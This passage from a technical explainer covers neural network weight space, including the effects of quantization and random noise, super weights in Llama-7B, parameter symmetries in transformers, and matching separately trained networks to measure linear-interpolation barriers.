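Quantization changes nearly every weight by rounding it to the nearest value on a grid. An 8-bit number can take 256 values and a 4-bit number only 16. In *The Super Weight in Large Language Models*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2024) rounded both the weights and the activations (the intermediate values a network computes from its input) to 8 bits. This raised the perplexity of Llama-7B on Wikipedia text from 5.68 to 5.83, and that of OLMo-7B from 7.51 to 8.70. Many models now come with 4-bit weights. OpenAI, for example, released its gpt-oss models in August 2025 with most of their weights in a 4-bit format, after a final stage of training that took the rounding into account.

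Rounding the weights does little damage because most of the rounding errors cancel. Suppose that a neuron's weights have a standard deviation of 1 and lie between −3 and 3. If they are rounded to 16 evenly spaced values, the spacing is 0.4, so no error exceeds 0.2 and the typical error is 0.12. If the neuron has 4,096 inputs of size 1, the errors could add up to 819 in the worst case. If the errors are independent, they typically add up to only about 7.4, because the sum of random errors grows with the square root of their number.

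Whether an error of 7.4 is small depends on the exact sum. As with averaging in wide networks, having many inputs reduces the relative error only if the weighted inputs share a signal. If they do and their sum is 1,000, the error is 0.7%. If they have nothing in common, their sum is typically about 64 and the error is 12%, a percentage that stays the same however many inputs there are.

In this example, rounding moves the weights by about 12% of their distance from the origin, far less than the distance to a network trained from another seed. The rounded network's good performance therefore gives little information about the many good solutions farther away.

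Rounding works badly if a few values are much larger than the rest. If one weight in the example were 30, the grid would have to stretch from −3 to 30 with a spacing of 2.2, and almost all the other weights would round to one of two values. Engineers therefore round weights in small groups or store the outliers separately. Outliers among the activations cause the same problem. When Yu and colleagues excluded only the most extreme activation from rounding and restored it afterwards, the perplexity of OLMo-7B fell from 8.70 to 7.80, which reversed about three quarters of the increase caused by rounding.

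### Adding random noise

Gan and Isola (2026), in *Neural Thickets*, added random noise with a standard deviation of 0.001 to every weight of Qwen2.5 models, which range from 0.5 billion to 32 billion weights. They tested 500 noisy copies of each model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school math questions, and Countdown, in which the model combines given numbers to reach a target. None of the smallest model's copies matched or beat the original on GSM8K, and 8% did on Countdown. For the largest model, 64% did on GSM8K and 60% on Countdown. The share of copies that improved accuracy by a given margin, such as 5%, also rose steadily with model size.

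The noise per weight was the same for every model, so the larger models moved farther in weight space. The typical distance is 0.001·√N, where N is the number of weights, or about 22 for the smallest model and 179 for the largest. The larger models still tolerated the noise better. If noise only shifted the score up or down at random, about half of the copies would match or beat the original, so the 64% figure is less surprising than it sounds. The difference between small and large models is more informative, because almost any noise harms a small model, while noise helps a large one about as often as it hurts.

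However, the noisy copies had different strengths. Gan and Isola ranked 500 copies on seven tasks, including math, programming, story writing and chemistry. Copies that did especially well on one task tended to do worse on others, and the rankings for different tasks had less in common in larger models.

This can happen because pretraining minimizes an average over many kinds of text. At that minimum, a small change to the weights can make the model better at one task and worse at another while hardly changing the average. Gan and Isola saw the same pattern in a small network that predicts the next value of a curve. When they trained it on several types of curve, copies with noise added to the weights continued a given curve in many different ways, and some fitted a straight line much better than the original did. When they trained it only on straight lines, the original was already nearly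 perfect and noise did not improve it. When the network was untrained, noise of this size hardly changed the output, and there were no good solutions nearby.

One training method uses this effect by making up to 5,000 copies of a model with random changes to the weights, testing each on 200 example problems, keeping the best 50 and combining their answers by vote. On GSM8K, this raised accuracy from 58.8% to 76.4% for a model with 1.5 billion weights, and from 79.8% to 87.1% for one with 3 billion. Much of the gain comes from the vote, since the best single copy is considerably less accurate.

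Gan and Isola also note that part of the improvement is superficial. A strict checker marks a right answer as wrong if it isn't in the expected format, and noise can fix the format without improving the arithmetic. In the 3-billion-weight model, 19.0% of the test questions were newly marked correct only because the format changed, and 12.3% because the answer itself went from wrong to right.

Adding noise is a limited test of whether weights matter about equally. The average damage depends only on the average eigenvalue, so a few extremely sensitive weights could go unnoticed among billions. Noise of 0.001 also changes a weight of size 1 by only 0.1%. Rounding usually changes a weight that large by a small fraction of its value, and pruning by size leaves it alone. Finding out whether a few large weights are indispensable therefore requires deleting them individually.

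### Super weights

Yu and colleagues found that deleting one particular weight ruins Llama-7B, a language model with about 7 billion weights. They called this weight a super weight. The table gives the average accuracy on seven sets of test questions and the perplexity on Wikipedia text.

| Change to Llama-7B | Accuracy | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| None | 70.1% | 5.67 |
| Delete 7,000 other very large weights | 69.2% | 6.08 |
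| Delete the super weight | 35.1% | 1,211 |
| Delete the super weight, but restore the extreme activation it causes | 50.1% | 721 |

The super weight is important because of its position, although it isn't the largest weight in the model. For each token, a transformer keeps a list of numbers (4,096 in Llama-7B), and every layer adds its output to those numbers. In an early layer, the super weight multiplies an already large value, and the layer adds the product to one number in the list. Later layers add little to that number, so it stays huge through most of the network. Deleting the super weight reduces that number by 75%.

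Sun, Chen and colleagues described these very large activations in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models* before anyone traced them to single weights. Some are 100,000 times larger than other activations, yet they stay nearly the same whatever the input, so they work like constants that the model adds to its calculations.

A constant in one entry can affect everything else because each layer rescales a token's list of numbers to a standard length. Suppose that 4,095 entries have size 1 and one has size 2,000. Rescaling the list to length 64 shrinks the ordinary entries to 0.03 and leaves 64 in the extreme one, so almost nothing specific to the token remains. *The Spike, the Sparse and the Sink* (Sun, Canziani and colleagues, 2026) found that different tokens with extreme values become nearly identical after rescaling. The attention mechanism, by which a model draws on earlier tokens,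 can then use them as a fixed default target. The effect is strongest for the first token of a text. In the seven models examined, more than 98% of the vocabulary produced extreme values in that position, because the first token can attend only to itself and so always goes through the same calculation. Near the end of the network, a few layers add values of the opposite sign and cancel the extreme ones.

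Deleting the super weight disturbs this arrangement for every input. Given the prompt "Summer is hot. Winter is", Llama-7B gave "cold" a probability of 81.4%. Without the super weight, its most likely next word was "the", at 9.0%. Common words and punctuation marks displaced the meaningful ones. Restoring the extreme activation by hand recovered only about 42% of the lost accuracy, so the super weight also acts in other ways.

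Later studies confirm the effect in some models but not all. Subramanian and colleagues deleted the super weights that Yu and colleagues had listed for five models, between one and six in each, and all five models collapsed. The perplexity of OLMo-1B rose from 13 to about 48,000. Deleting the two largest weights of five other models had no measurable effect. These models may still have super weights, because size is a poor way to find them. Yu and colleagues instead look for extreme values entering and leaving the same layer.

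Results are also mixed for mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through a few of many subnetworks called experts. *Efficient Expert Pruning for Sparse Mixture-of-Experts Language Models* (2024) reports that keeping only four well-chosen experts maintained or improved most scores, while choosing them by frequency of use often did badly. *Unveiling Super Experts in Mixture-of-Experts Large Language Models* (2025) reports that removing a few particular experts from Qwen3-30B-A3B or DeepSeek-R1 caused repetitive output and a loss of reasoning ability. Removing three other experts from the Qwen model raised its perplexity only from 8.70 to 8.71. Wesel (2025), in *Language models are getting harder to kill*, found that deleting just one weight inside a critical Qwen3 expert could make the model produce nonsense. The other mixture-of-experts models in this small test still worked without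 their candidate super weights. Wesel suspects that spreading tokens evenly over the experts keeps any one weight from becoming critical, but did not test this by training models.

Sun, Canziani and colleagues studied extreme activations, though not super weights themselves, by training 7-billion-weight models from scratch and changing how the layers rescale their inputs and outputs. In the standard design, the largest activation was 3,818 and the perplexity was 10.1. In one alternative, they were 92 and 10.0. Extreme activations are thus a by-product of a common design and not a requirement for good performance. If super weights matter mainly because they produce such activations, a model with the alternative design should have no super weights, but the researchers didn't delete weights to check.

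Super weights show that the premise that weights have similar relevance is false for several widely used models. The version Liu and colleagues used in their proof, which requires the median contribution to be at least a fixed fraction of the largest, fails most clearly. The premise has to be limited to nearly all the weights. Models with known super weights have at most six of them among billions of weights, and deleting thousands of other large weights from Llama-7B lowered accuracy by less than one percentage point.

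Networks with super weights can still perform alike when their weights are very different, because each network can use different weights to produce its constants. Yu and colleagues list super weights in different layers and positions for different models. Within one model, however, the positions are fixed. When Subramanian and colleagues fed OLMo-1B 1,000 texts, the same nine weights produced the largest activations every time.

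The rest of the network is fitted to its super weights, so changing them alone harms performance. When Subramanian and colleagues trained only 100 to 8,192 of the weights they had identified as super weights in OLMo-1B, its accuracy on a multiple-choice science test fell from 60.7% to about 25%, the level of guessing. Training 4,096 randomly chosen weights in the same layers raised accuracy from 60.7% to 64.2%, though they ran this comparison with only one seed. A super weight is a stiff direction along a single axis of weight space, while the ordinary weights around it can still change in many ways without much effect.

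## Different weights that compute exactly the same function

A symmetry changes a network's weights but leaves its outputs exactly the same for every input, no matter how far the weights move, whereas deleting, rounding or adding noise to weights nearly always changes the outputs at least a little. Symmetries are a third way, besides compensation and averaging, that networks with very different weights can perform alike.

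### Swaps, rescaling and sign flips

The six-weight network from the first section computes the absolute difference between its two inputs when a = (1, −1), b = (−1, 1) and v = (1, 1). It still computes the same function if we swap its two neurons, then multiply the first neuron's incoming weights by 10 and divide its outgoing weight by 10.

| Setting | a | b | v | Output for 3 and 1 | Output for 1 and 3 | Distance from original |
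|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | (1, −1) | (−1, 1) | (1, 1) | 2 + 0 = 2 | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0 |
| Swapped | (−1, 1) | (1, −1) | (1, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 2 + 0 = 2 | 4 |
| Swapped and rescaled | (−10, 10) | (1, −1) | (0.1, 1) | 0 + 2 = 2 | 0.1 × 20 + 0 = 2 | 15.8 |

The swap only reorders the terms of a sum. The rescaling works because max(0, cz) = c · max(0, z) for any positive c, so the neuron's activity rises tenfold and the smaller outgoing weight cancels the increase. A negative c would not work, because the neuron would respond to the opposite inputs. Any positive factor is allowed, so rescaling produces a continuous line of equivalent settings, while swapping produces separate points. If a neuron has an offset (a constant added to its weighted sum), it is swapped and rescaled along with the incoming weights.

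A network's symmetries depend on its nonlinear function. Many older networks use tanh, an S-shaped function that runs from −1 to 1. Tanh does not allow rescaling, because tanh(10) is almost exactly 1 while 10 · tanh(1) is 7.6. But tanh(−z) = −tanh(z), so flipping the signs of all of a neuron's incoming weights, its offset and all of its outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. For example, 2 · tanh(0.5x) and −2 · tanh(−0.5x) are the same function.

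*Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (Zhao, Walters and Yu, 2025) surveys many other cases. Softmax, which turns logits into probabilities, gives the same output when all the logits shift by the same amount. Logits of 2 and 1 give 73% and 27%, and so do logits of 5 and 4. Adding the same list of numbers to each label's weights therefore leaves the probabilities unchanged. Batch normalization standardizes each neuron's summed input over a batch of examples. This cancels any positive rescaling of the neuron's incoming weights, so no other weight has to change. Any change that preserves the function of one part of a network also preserves the function of the whole, so all of these operations also work inside deep networks.

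### Counting the copies

A layer of n neurons can be ordered in n! ways, which is 2 for two neurons, 3,628,800 for ten, and about 10^1166 for 512. With tanh, the signs of each neuron's incoming and outgoing weights can also be flipped, which brings the number of equivalent weight settings for the 512-neuron layer to about 10^1320. The orders of different layers multiply, so three hidden layers of 512 neurons have about 10^3499 equivalent settings even without sign flips.

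Most of these copies are far apart. If we shuffle 512 neurons at random, only one stays in its place on average, so nearly every neuron's weights replace another's. If the weights of different neurons are roughly at right angles, the shuffled layer lies about √2 times its own length from the original. Two layers trained from different seeds are about as far apart.

Each neuron in a layer draws its starting weights from the same distribution, so every ordering of the same starting neurons is equally likely. If two training runs started from reordered copies of the same network and used the same batches, gradient descent would update corresponding neurons identically, and the trained networks would also be reordered copies of each other.

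Rescaled copies of a network do not stay equivalent during training. In the earlier one-neuron example, dividing the incoming weight by 10 and multiplying the outgoing weight by 10 raised the larger eigenvalue from 2 to 100.01. A gradient step with the same learning rate therefore changes the rescaled neuron's output by about 50 times as much.

According to the research notes *Symmetries of Neural Networks* (2023), Chen, Lu and Hecht-Nielsen (1993) and Kůrková and Kainen (1994) both pointed out that large networks have immense numbers of copies of the best weights, and that this can help explain why training from different starting points leads to nearly equal behavior. But bad settings of the weights generally have just as many copies as good ones. The copies therefore explain why equally good settings can lie in very different places, without making training more likely to find one.

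Continuous symmetries account for only a small share of the directions in weight space. In *Sharp Covering-Number Bounds for Feedforward ReLU Networks via Parameter Symmetries*, Deng, Shen and Xiong (2026) asked how many functions are needed so that every function a network with bounded weights can compute is within ε of at least one of them. For a network with S weights and offsets and H hidden neurons that use ReLU, max(0, z), this number grows as (1/ε)^(S − H), because each hidden neuron can be rescaled without changing the function. The possible orderings of the hidden neurons only divide the number by a constant. A network with 784 inputs, two hidden layers of 512 neurons and one output has 665,089 weights and offsets and 1,024 hidden neurons, so rescaling accounts for 0.15% of the directions.

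### The symmetries of a transformer

Transformers have more symmetries than simple layered networks, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) gives the equations for the main ones. A transformer keeps a list of numbers for each token, called the residual stream. Each layer reads from this stream and adds to it, first through attention and then through a feed-forward network.

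Attention consists of several heads that work in parallel. Each head multiplies a token's list x by three matrices to get a query xW_Q, a key xW_K and a value xW_V, which are shorter lists, for example of 64 numbers. To score how much token m draws on token n, the head multiplies m's query by n's key entry by entry and adds up the products. Softmax turns the scores into shares that add up to 100%. The head uses these shares to take a weighted average of the values, multiplies the result by an output matrix W_O and adds it to the residual stream.

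Because the results of the heads are added together, their order doesn't matter.

The queries and keys affect the output only through the scores. For example, the query (3, 1) and the key (2, 4) have the score 3 × 2 + 1 × 4 = 10. Adding the first entry of every query to its second turns this query into (3, 4), and subtracting the second entry of every key from its first turns this key into (−2, 4). The score is still 3 × (−2) + 4 × 4 = 10. In general, multiplying W_Q by any invertible matrix M and W_K by the transposed inverse of M leaves the scores unchanged, because they depend on the two matrices only through the product W_Q W_Kᵀ, in which the two changes cancel.

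The same is true of the values and the output matrix. Replacing W_V with W_V M and W_O with M⁻¹W_O leaves the result unchanged. The head averages the values over tokens, so after the averaging, M⁻¹ undoes the mixing that M applied to each value's entries.

Rotating the whole residual stream also leaves the function unchanged. To do this, one multiplies every matrix that writes to the stream, including the one that turns tokens into lists of numbers, by a rotation, and every matrix that reads from it by the inverse. The only other step rescales each list to a standard length, and rotation does not affect lengths. For example, (3, 4) and (−4, 3) are a quarter turn apart, and both have length 5. Multiplying the whole stream by a positive constant also makes no difference, since the rescaling removes it. *ARO* (2026) notes that all the layers have to share one rotation because they add to the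 same stream.

Many models also multiply each entry by a trained constant after this rescaling. Li and Shen first move these constants into the matrices that follow, which leaves the function unchanged. Some models subtract the average of the entries before rescaling. *Transformer models are gauge invariant* (2024) shows that the rotation must then leave any list whose entries are all equal unchanged.

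The neurons in a transformer's feed-forward network can be in any order. Rescaling works if the nonlinear function is max(0, z), but not for the smoother functions that many transformers use. Many recent models have a gated version of the network, which applies the nonlinear function to one of two lists and then multiplies the lists entry by entry. Multiplying any entry of the other list by a nonzero constant and dividing its outgoing weights by the same constant leaves the output unchanged.

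Rotating the activity of the feed-forward neurons generally changes the function the network computes, because the nonlinear function treats each neuron separately. For example, max(0, z) turns (1, −1) into (1, 0), and rotating that by 45 degrees gives (0.71, 0.71). Rotating first gives (1.41, 0), which max(0, z) leaves unchanged.

### What rotary position encoding restricts

Attention needs information about each token's position in the text. The original transformer provided it by adding a list of numbers for each position to the list for the token there. In *Functional Equivalence in Attention* (2026), Tran, Bui and colleagues show that this addition does not restrict the symmetries of attention, because it only shifts the input.

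Rotary position encoding, which many current models use, works inside the scores. It divides the entries of each query and key into pairs and rotates each pair by an angle proportional to the token's position. The score then depends on the distance between the two tokens through a rotation R that sits between the query and the key:

score = x_m W_Q R W_Kᵀ x_nᵀ

The matrix M and its inverse now cancel only if MR = RM for every distance. The change in the earlier example does not meet this condition. If R turns keys by a quarter turn, the original key (2, 4) becomes (−4, 2), and its score with the query (3, 1) is −10. The altered key (−2, 4) becomes (−4, −2), and its score with the altered query (3, 4) is −20.

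The only changes that still preserve the function are those that rotate and scale each pair of entries separately. Each pair has two free numbers, one for rotation and one for scale, so a head with 64-number queries has 64 free directions here instead of 64² = 4,096. *Gauge Fiber Bundle Geometry of Transformers* (2026) describes the same reduction. The transformer's other symmetries remain. Some models save memory by having several heads share one set of keys and values, and *GaugeQuant* (2026) notes that these heads must also share any change to their values.

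The table shows what this means for a model with 12 layers, each with 12 attention heads and 3,072 feed-forward neurons. The model represents each token with 768 numbers, and each query, key and value has 64 numbers.

| Symmetry | Without rotary encoding | With rotary encoding |
|---|---|---|
| Query-key changes | 589,824 directions | 9,216 directions |
| Value-output changes | 589,824 directions | 589,824 directions |
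| Rotation of the residual stream | 294,528 directions | 294,528 directions |
| Order of heads | 479,001,600 per layer | 479,001,600 per layer |
| Order of feed-forward neurons | about 10^9381 per layer | about 10^9381 per layer |

The first two rows add up to about 1.18 million directions without rotary encoding. This agrees with *Complete Characterization of Gauge Symmetries in Transformer Architectures* (Wang and Wang, 2026), which counts more than 1.1 million redundant directions in a transformer with 110 million weights, or about 1%. Wang and Wang also changed the weights of trained GPT-2 models, which had 124 million to 1.5 billion weights, using these symmetries. The outputs stayed the same to within numerical precision, while changes that broke the symmetries caused large errors.

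### When equal functions imply related weights

Networks whose weights are related by a symmetry compute the same function. For attention, Tran and colleagues prove that the converse also holds, except when some weight matrix has less than full rank or two heads have the same product W_Q W_Kᵀ. Randomly drawn weights have zero probability of meeting either condition.

Robert Hecht-Nielsen's 1990 paper *On the Algebraic Structure of Feedforward Network Weight Spaces* began this line of research by describing the exchange of neurons. Hecht-Nielsen also showed that a search need not cover all of weight space. Zhao and colleagues describe his construction, a cone that contains a reordered copy of every weight setting and, for one hidden layer of h neurons, fills only 1/h of the space. In the six-weight network, for example, requiring v₁ to be at least as large as v₂ halves the space without losing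 any function.

Héctor Sussmann answered the converse question for networks with one hidden layer of tanh neurons in 1992. He proved that two such networks compute the same function only if swaps and sign flips turn one into the other, provided that neither is reducible. A network is reducible if a smaller network can compute the same function. Farrugia-Roberts (2023), in *Functional Equivalence and Path Connectivity of Reducible Hyperbolic Tangent Networks*, lists the four ways this can happen:

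- A neuron's outgoing weight is zero.
- A neuron's incoming weight is zero, so its activity is constant.
- Two neurons have the same incoming weight and offset.
- Two neurons have exactly opposite incoming weights and offsets.

An irreducible network with h neurons has exactly h! · 2^h equivalent settings, all separate points. A reducible network has infinitely many, and Farrugia-Roberts proved that they form one connected set. An idle neuron, whose outgoing weight is zero, makes it possible to move between them:

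1. Give the idle neuron the same incoming weight and offset as a working one. This has no effect on the output.
2. Gradually shift the outgoing weight from the working neuron to its new twin. The output stays the same because both have the same activity.
3. The original neuron is now idle, and its incoming weight and offset are free to change.

Three such moves swap two neurons, using the idle one as temporary storage. If half of the neurons are unnecessary, a path of at most seven straight segments connects any two equivalent weight settings. Kuditipudi and colleagues use spare neurons in a similar way to build paths between dropout-stable networks, but their paths only keep the loss low, while these keep the function exactly the same.

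Randomly chosen weights are almost never exactly reducible. Farrugia-Roberts argues that reducible weights may still matter because training does not choose weights at random. Casper and colleagues found repeated units in wide networks, which gives this argument some support, though units that repeat only approximately give only approximate equivalence.

### Hidden symmetries in ReLU networks

The converse is harder to settle for networks that use max(0, z). Such a network computes a function made of flat pieces that meet at folds. Each neuron in the first layer creates a straight fold where its weighted sum crosses zero, and the folds of later neurons bend where they cross those from earlier layers.

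In 2020, David Rolnick and Konrad Kording used this geometry to recover a network's weights from its function, up to reordering and rescaling its neurons. Their proof assumes that the folds of any two neurons in adjacent layers cross, and that each flat piece corresponds to a single pattern of active and inactive neurons. That year, Mary Phuong and Christoph Lampert proved that if no layer is wider than the one before it, there is a region of weight space with positive volume where reordering and rescaling are the only symmetries. Grigsby, Lindsey and Rolnick (2023), in *Hidden Symmetries of ReLU Networks*, proved the same for networks with no layer narrower than the input. Grillo and Montúfar (2026), in *Most ReLU Networks Admit Identifiable Parameters*, extended the result to every architecture whose input and hidden layers are all at least two neurons wide.

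These theorems are weaker than Sussmann's because they rule out further symmetries only in some region of weight space. Other regions, which also have positive volume, do have further symmetries, which Grigsby and colleagues call hidden symmetries. They describe several ways these arise, two of which are easy to see in small examples.

Suppose a second-layer neuron computes max(0, −2h₁ − 3h₂ − 1), where h₁ and h₂ are the activities of two first-layer neurons. These activities are never negative, so the neuron always outputs 0, and changing −2 to −2.5 doesn't change the network's output for any input.

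In the other case, a neuron is useful but one of its weights is not. Let h₁ = max(0, x) and h₂ = max(0, −x), and let a second-layer neuron compute max(0, h₂ − 5h₁). If x is positive, h₂ is zero and the neuron is off. If x is negative, h₁ is zero and the neuron outputs −x. Because h₁ and the second-layer neuron are never active together, changing the weight of −5 to −4 or −500 would not change the function.

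Grigsby and colleagues estimated how common hidden symmetries are at random starting weights. The probability of having none fell toward zero as networks became deeper and rose toward one as the input and the layers became wider together. Grillo and Montúfar found networks that have continuous families of equivalents beyond rescaling, even though no neuron can be removed from them. So, unlike in Sussmann's tanh networks, irreducibility does not guarantee that swaps and the other standard symmetries are the only ones.

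Hidden symmetries exist only at particular settings of the weights. Deng and colleagues proved that, for ReLU networks, reordering and positive rescaling are the only sufficiently smooth rules that apply to all of weight space and preserve the function. For neural networks in general, *Discovering Symmetries in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2026) still describes the existence and number of symmetries as open questions.

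Even a complete account of which weights compute the same function would not fully explain equal performance, because the theorems assume that two functions are exactly equal. *Parameter identifiability of a deep feedforward ReLU neural network* (2021), for example, requires equality on a whole region of inputs, so agreement on a million test items is not enough. Networks trained from different seeds, such as Kim and colleagues' eight language models, do not compute exactly the same function. Exact symmetry therefore can't fully account for the relation between two trained networks, although reordering the neurons in one may still make them similar.

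### Symmetry does not require similar relevance

The symmetries above exist regardless of how much each weight matters. In the six-weight network, setting any one weight to zero makes some answers wrong, yet the two neurons can still be swapped and each can still be rescaled without changing any answer. Removing any neuron from an irreducible tanh network with 512 neurons changes its function, yet about 10^1320 different weight settings compute that same function.

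Reordering the feed-forward neurons of Llama-7B can also move its super weight to a different position, and deleting it there would do the same damage. The super weight writes to one of the residual stream's 4,096 entries. A random rotation of the stream would spread this contribution over all the entries, each with about 1/64 of the original size. The rotated model would compute exactly the same function, but deleting any one of these 4,096 weights would remove very little of the contribution. Whether a model depends on one critical weight is therefore partly determined by which of the equivalent sets of weights it uses. *GaugeQuant* uses this freedom to choose rotations that suppress outliers before rounding.

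Weights can also be similarly relevant without any symmetry. In the earlier weighted sum of 1,000 uncorrelated inputs, all the weights are equally relevant. But no other setting of the weights computes the same function, because setting one input to 1 and the others to 0 gives that input's weight.

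## Whether separately trained networks match after their symmetries are removed

Two separately trained networks that are not exactly equivalent could still be nearly the same solution once their symmetries are accounted for. Researchers test this by matching the networks, which means using the symmetries to bring one network's weights as close as possible to the other's. If the networks are nearly the same solution, interpolating between their matched weights should give a network that performs about as well as either one.

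### Blending two networks

A blend takes a fraction 1 − t of each weight from network A and a fraction t from network B. As t goes from 0 to 1, the blend moves in a straight line through weight space from A to B. If L is the loss, the barrier is

barrier(A, B) = max over t of L((1 − t)·A + t·B) − ½[L(A) + L(B)]

Some researchers subtract (1 − t)·L(A) + t·L(B) instead, which gives the same result if A and B have equal losses. Two networks are linearly connected if their barrier is close to zero.

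Two networks that compute the same function can have a high barrier between them. The six-weight network and the copy with its two neurons swapped both compute |x₁ − x₂|, but their blend computes |1 − 2t| · |x₁ − x₂|. Halfway between them, the incoming weights cancel, so the output is zero for every input. For inputs 3 and 1, the squared error is 0 at both ends and 4 in the middle. Swapping the neurons back removes the barrier. Speck and Shepard blended the weights of their GPT-2 runs without matching them first, so the barrier of 4.9 between the runs is not evidence that the runs found different solutions.

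### From curved paths to reordered neurons

In 2018, groups led by Timur Garipov and Felix Draxler found low-loss paths between separately trained image classifiers. According to Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, Garipov's group used simple curves and chains of straight segments, while Draxler's group started from a straight line and repeatedly bent it toward lower loss. These paths showed that good solutions are not isolated points in weight space. But a path with enough bends can connect networks that have little in common, because it can replace one network's neurons with the other's a few at a time, as the path between dropout-stable networks does.

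A straight line is a stricter test. According to *Beyond Structural Symmetries* (2026), Jonathan Frankle and colleagues found straight lines of low loss in 2020 between networks that shared their early training and then continued with different random choices. In 2021, Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured that such lines would also connect networks trained from different seeds, if the networks were wide enough and the neurons of one were first suitably reordered.

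*Git Re-Basin* (2022), by Samuel Ainsworth, Jonathan Hayase and Siddhartha Srinivasa, gave practical ways to find such an order. For ResNet-20 classifiers on CIFAR-10, the barrier fell to zero only when the networks were 32 times the standard width. VGG-16, another image classifier, needed 4 times its standard width. The paper left open two explanations for the barrier in narrower networks: the search might have missed a good order, or some other symmetry might matter.

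The result also depended on how the networks normalized their activity. According to *BUMP* (Kiss, Muntag and colleagues, 2026), the original demonstration worked only with layer normalization, which rescales the activity for each input separately. Keller Jordan and colleagues later extended it to batch normalization. They found that even after matching, the neurons' activity can vary much less in a blend than in either original network, and they corrected this by rescaling the activity (summarized in *From Approximation Rates to Loss-Landscape Barrier Decay in Shallow ReLU Networks*, 2026). The variance falls because blending averages imperfectly matched neurons. If two matched neurons in the first layer have summed inputs with variance 1 and correlation 0.5, the blended neuron's summed input has variance 0.75.

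Mean-field theory suggests why wider networks match more closely. If two networks' neurons are sampled from the same distribution, no neuron in one has an exact counterpart in the other, but the closest counterpart gets closer as the networks widen. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* mentions a 2024 proof that wide networks with one hidden layer become linearly connected after matching in this setting. But the improvement can be slow. For neurons with ten weights each, spread over all ten dimensions, the typical distance between matched neurons shrinks as N^(−1/10), so a network 100 times as wide has neurons only about 1.6 times closer to their counterparts.

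Another approach is to build networks whose neurons are not interchangeable. Derek Lim and colleagues did this in 2024 by fixing some of each neuron's weights in a particular pattern in advance. *Beyond Structural Symmetries* notes that these networks were linearly connected without matching. This supports the view that the order of the neurons causes much of the barrier in ordinary networks.

### Weight matching

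Weight matching compares neurons using only their weights, without any data. Suppose network A has two neurons with incoming weights (1, −1) and (−1, 1), network B has two with (−0.9, 1.1) and (1.2, −0.8), and all outgoing weights are 1. Multiplying corresponding incoming weights and adding the products gives a similarity score for each pair of neurons. A's first neuron has a score of −2 with B's first and 2 with B's second, and the scores for A's second neuron are the reverse. Swapping B's neurons therefore gives the highest total score and reduces the distance between the networks' weights from 4.01 to 0.32.

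With many layers, reordering one layer changes the best order for the next, so the method goes through the layers repeatedly. Transformers also need a rotation of the residual stream. Theus, Cabodi and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, adapted weight matching to them as follows:

1. Move the trained constants of the normalization steps into the neighboring weight matrices.
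2. Find the rotation that brings B's weights on the residual stream closest to A's. This has an exact solution.
3. Compare every attention head in a layer of A with every head in the same layer of B, using the products W_Q W_Kᵀ and W_V W_O, which don't depend on the symmetries inside a head. Pair the heads so that the total difference is as small as possible.
4. Reorder the feed-forward neurons so that their incoming and outgoing weights are as similar as possible to those of their partners.
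5. Repeat, because the best rotation depends on the pairings and the pairings depend on the rotation.

In their vision transformers, which process pictures as sequences of patches, the barrier stopped falling after five repetitions.

### Learned matching

Weight matching ignores the loss, so it can leave small mismatches that do a lot of damage together. Learned matching uses gradient descent to reduce the loss of the blends themselves. It changes only the symmetry transformations, so networks A and B still compute exactly what they did before:

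1. Start from the result of weight matching.
2. Blend A with the transformed B, using a random t. Theus and colleagues drew t between 0.4 and 0.6.
3. Measure the blend's loss on a batch of training examples.
4. Adjust the transformation of B in the direction that lowers this loss, keeping it a valid rotation or reordering.
5. Return to step 2 with a new t and a new batch.

Li and Shen transform both networks instead of only B, and draw t from the whole range between 0 and 1. They prove that transforming both networks gives no extra freedom, because any pair of transformations is equivalent to a single transformation of one network. Yet their method reduced the barrier for Pythia-160M from 0.27 to 0.18. The measured barrier therefore depends on how well the search works, and a barrier that remains after matching is only an upper limit on the lowest possible barrier.

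### Barriers between transformers

Theus and colleagues trained small vision transformers and two small GPT-2 language models from scratch. They tried weight matching, learned matching, and activation matching, which pairs neurons that respond similarly to the same inputs. They also tried a version of learned matching that could only reorder the entries of the residual stream, not rotate it.

| Method | Vision transformers, CIFAR-10 | Vision transformers, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, text from books |
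|---|---|---|---|
| No matching | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, reordering only | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

These results are good evidence that much of the distance between the networks comes from their coordinates. Weight matching removed 64% to 79% of the barrier without using the loss. Learned matching then left the pairing of heads and neurons essentially unchanged and mostly made small corrections to the rotation. But a barrier of 0.41 remained for GPT-2, so the worst blend had a perplexity about 50% higher than the original models.

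Li and Shen applied matching to much larger, publicly available models. They tested vision transformers on ImageNet and language models on Wikipedia text, and gave weight-matching results for only some of these models.

| Pair of models | No matching | Weight matching | Learned matching of both networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-Large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia-160M | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia-1B | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |
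| Pythia-6.9B | 3.74 | – | 0.18 |
| HF-1.8B | 7.50 | – | 0.55 |
| OLMo-7B | 8.10 | – | 1.53 |

A barrier of 6.28 multiplies perplexity by more than 500, while one of 0.18 raises it by about 20%. Without matching, blends near the middle between the two ViT-Large models labeled about 0.1% of images correctly, which is no better than guessing. After learned matching, the worst blend labeled 69.4% correctly, still well below the original models' 83.0% and 85.8%.

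OLMo-7B is the main exception. Its two versions had perplexities of 10.8 and 11.6, and their halfway blend had a perplexity of 51.8 even after matching. Size alone can't explain this, since the barrier for Pythia-6.9B was much lower after a search of the same length. Li and Shen suggest that training data, starting weights and the course of training also matter, but they did not test these factors separately.

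The models in each pair differ in training data as well as seed. One model in each Pythia pair trained on the Pile, a large text collection, and the other on a version without duplicates. The two HF-1.8B models trained on different collections. These comparisons are therefore harder tests than two runs that differ only in seed, and the remaining barriers may partly reflect differences in the data.

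### Bends, optimizers and generative models

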